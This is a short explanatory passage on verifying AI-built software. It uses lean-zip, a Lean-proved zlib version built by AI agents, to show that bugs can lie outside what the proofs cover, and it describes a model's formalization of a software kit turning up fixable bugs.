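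A reviewer should ask which parts of a system have no proof, as a different verified version of zlib shows. According to kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, ten AI agents built this version, lean-zip, and proved it correct in Lean without human help. The test that exposed the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime was run on lean-zip. It also exposed a denial-of-service bug, which lets an attacker make a program unavailable, according to the blog jmason.ie, which quotes the tester's report. Both bugs lay outside what the proofs cover, so rechecking the proofs would not have revealed them, but a reviewer with a list of the unproved parts would have known where to look.

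Verification can also help without proving the whole program correct. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had the model Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software kits, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs but note that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. It suits human reviewers well because each proposal concerns a specific fault, which a developer can reproduce and test without judging a complete contract.
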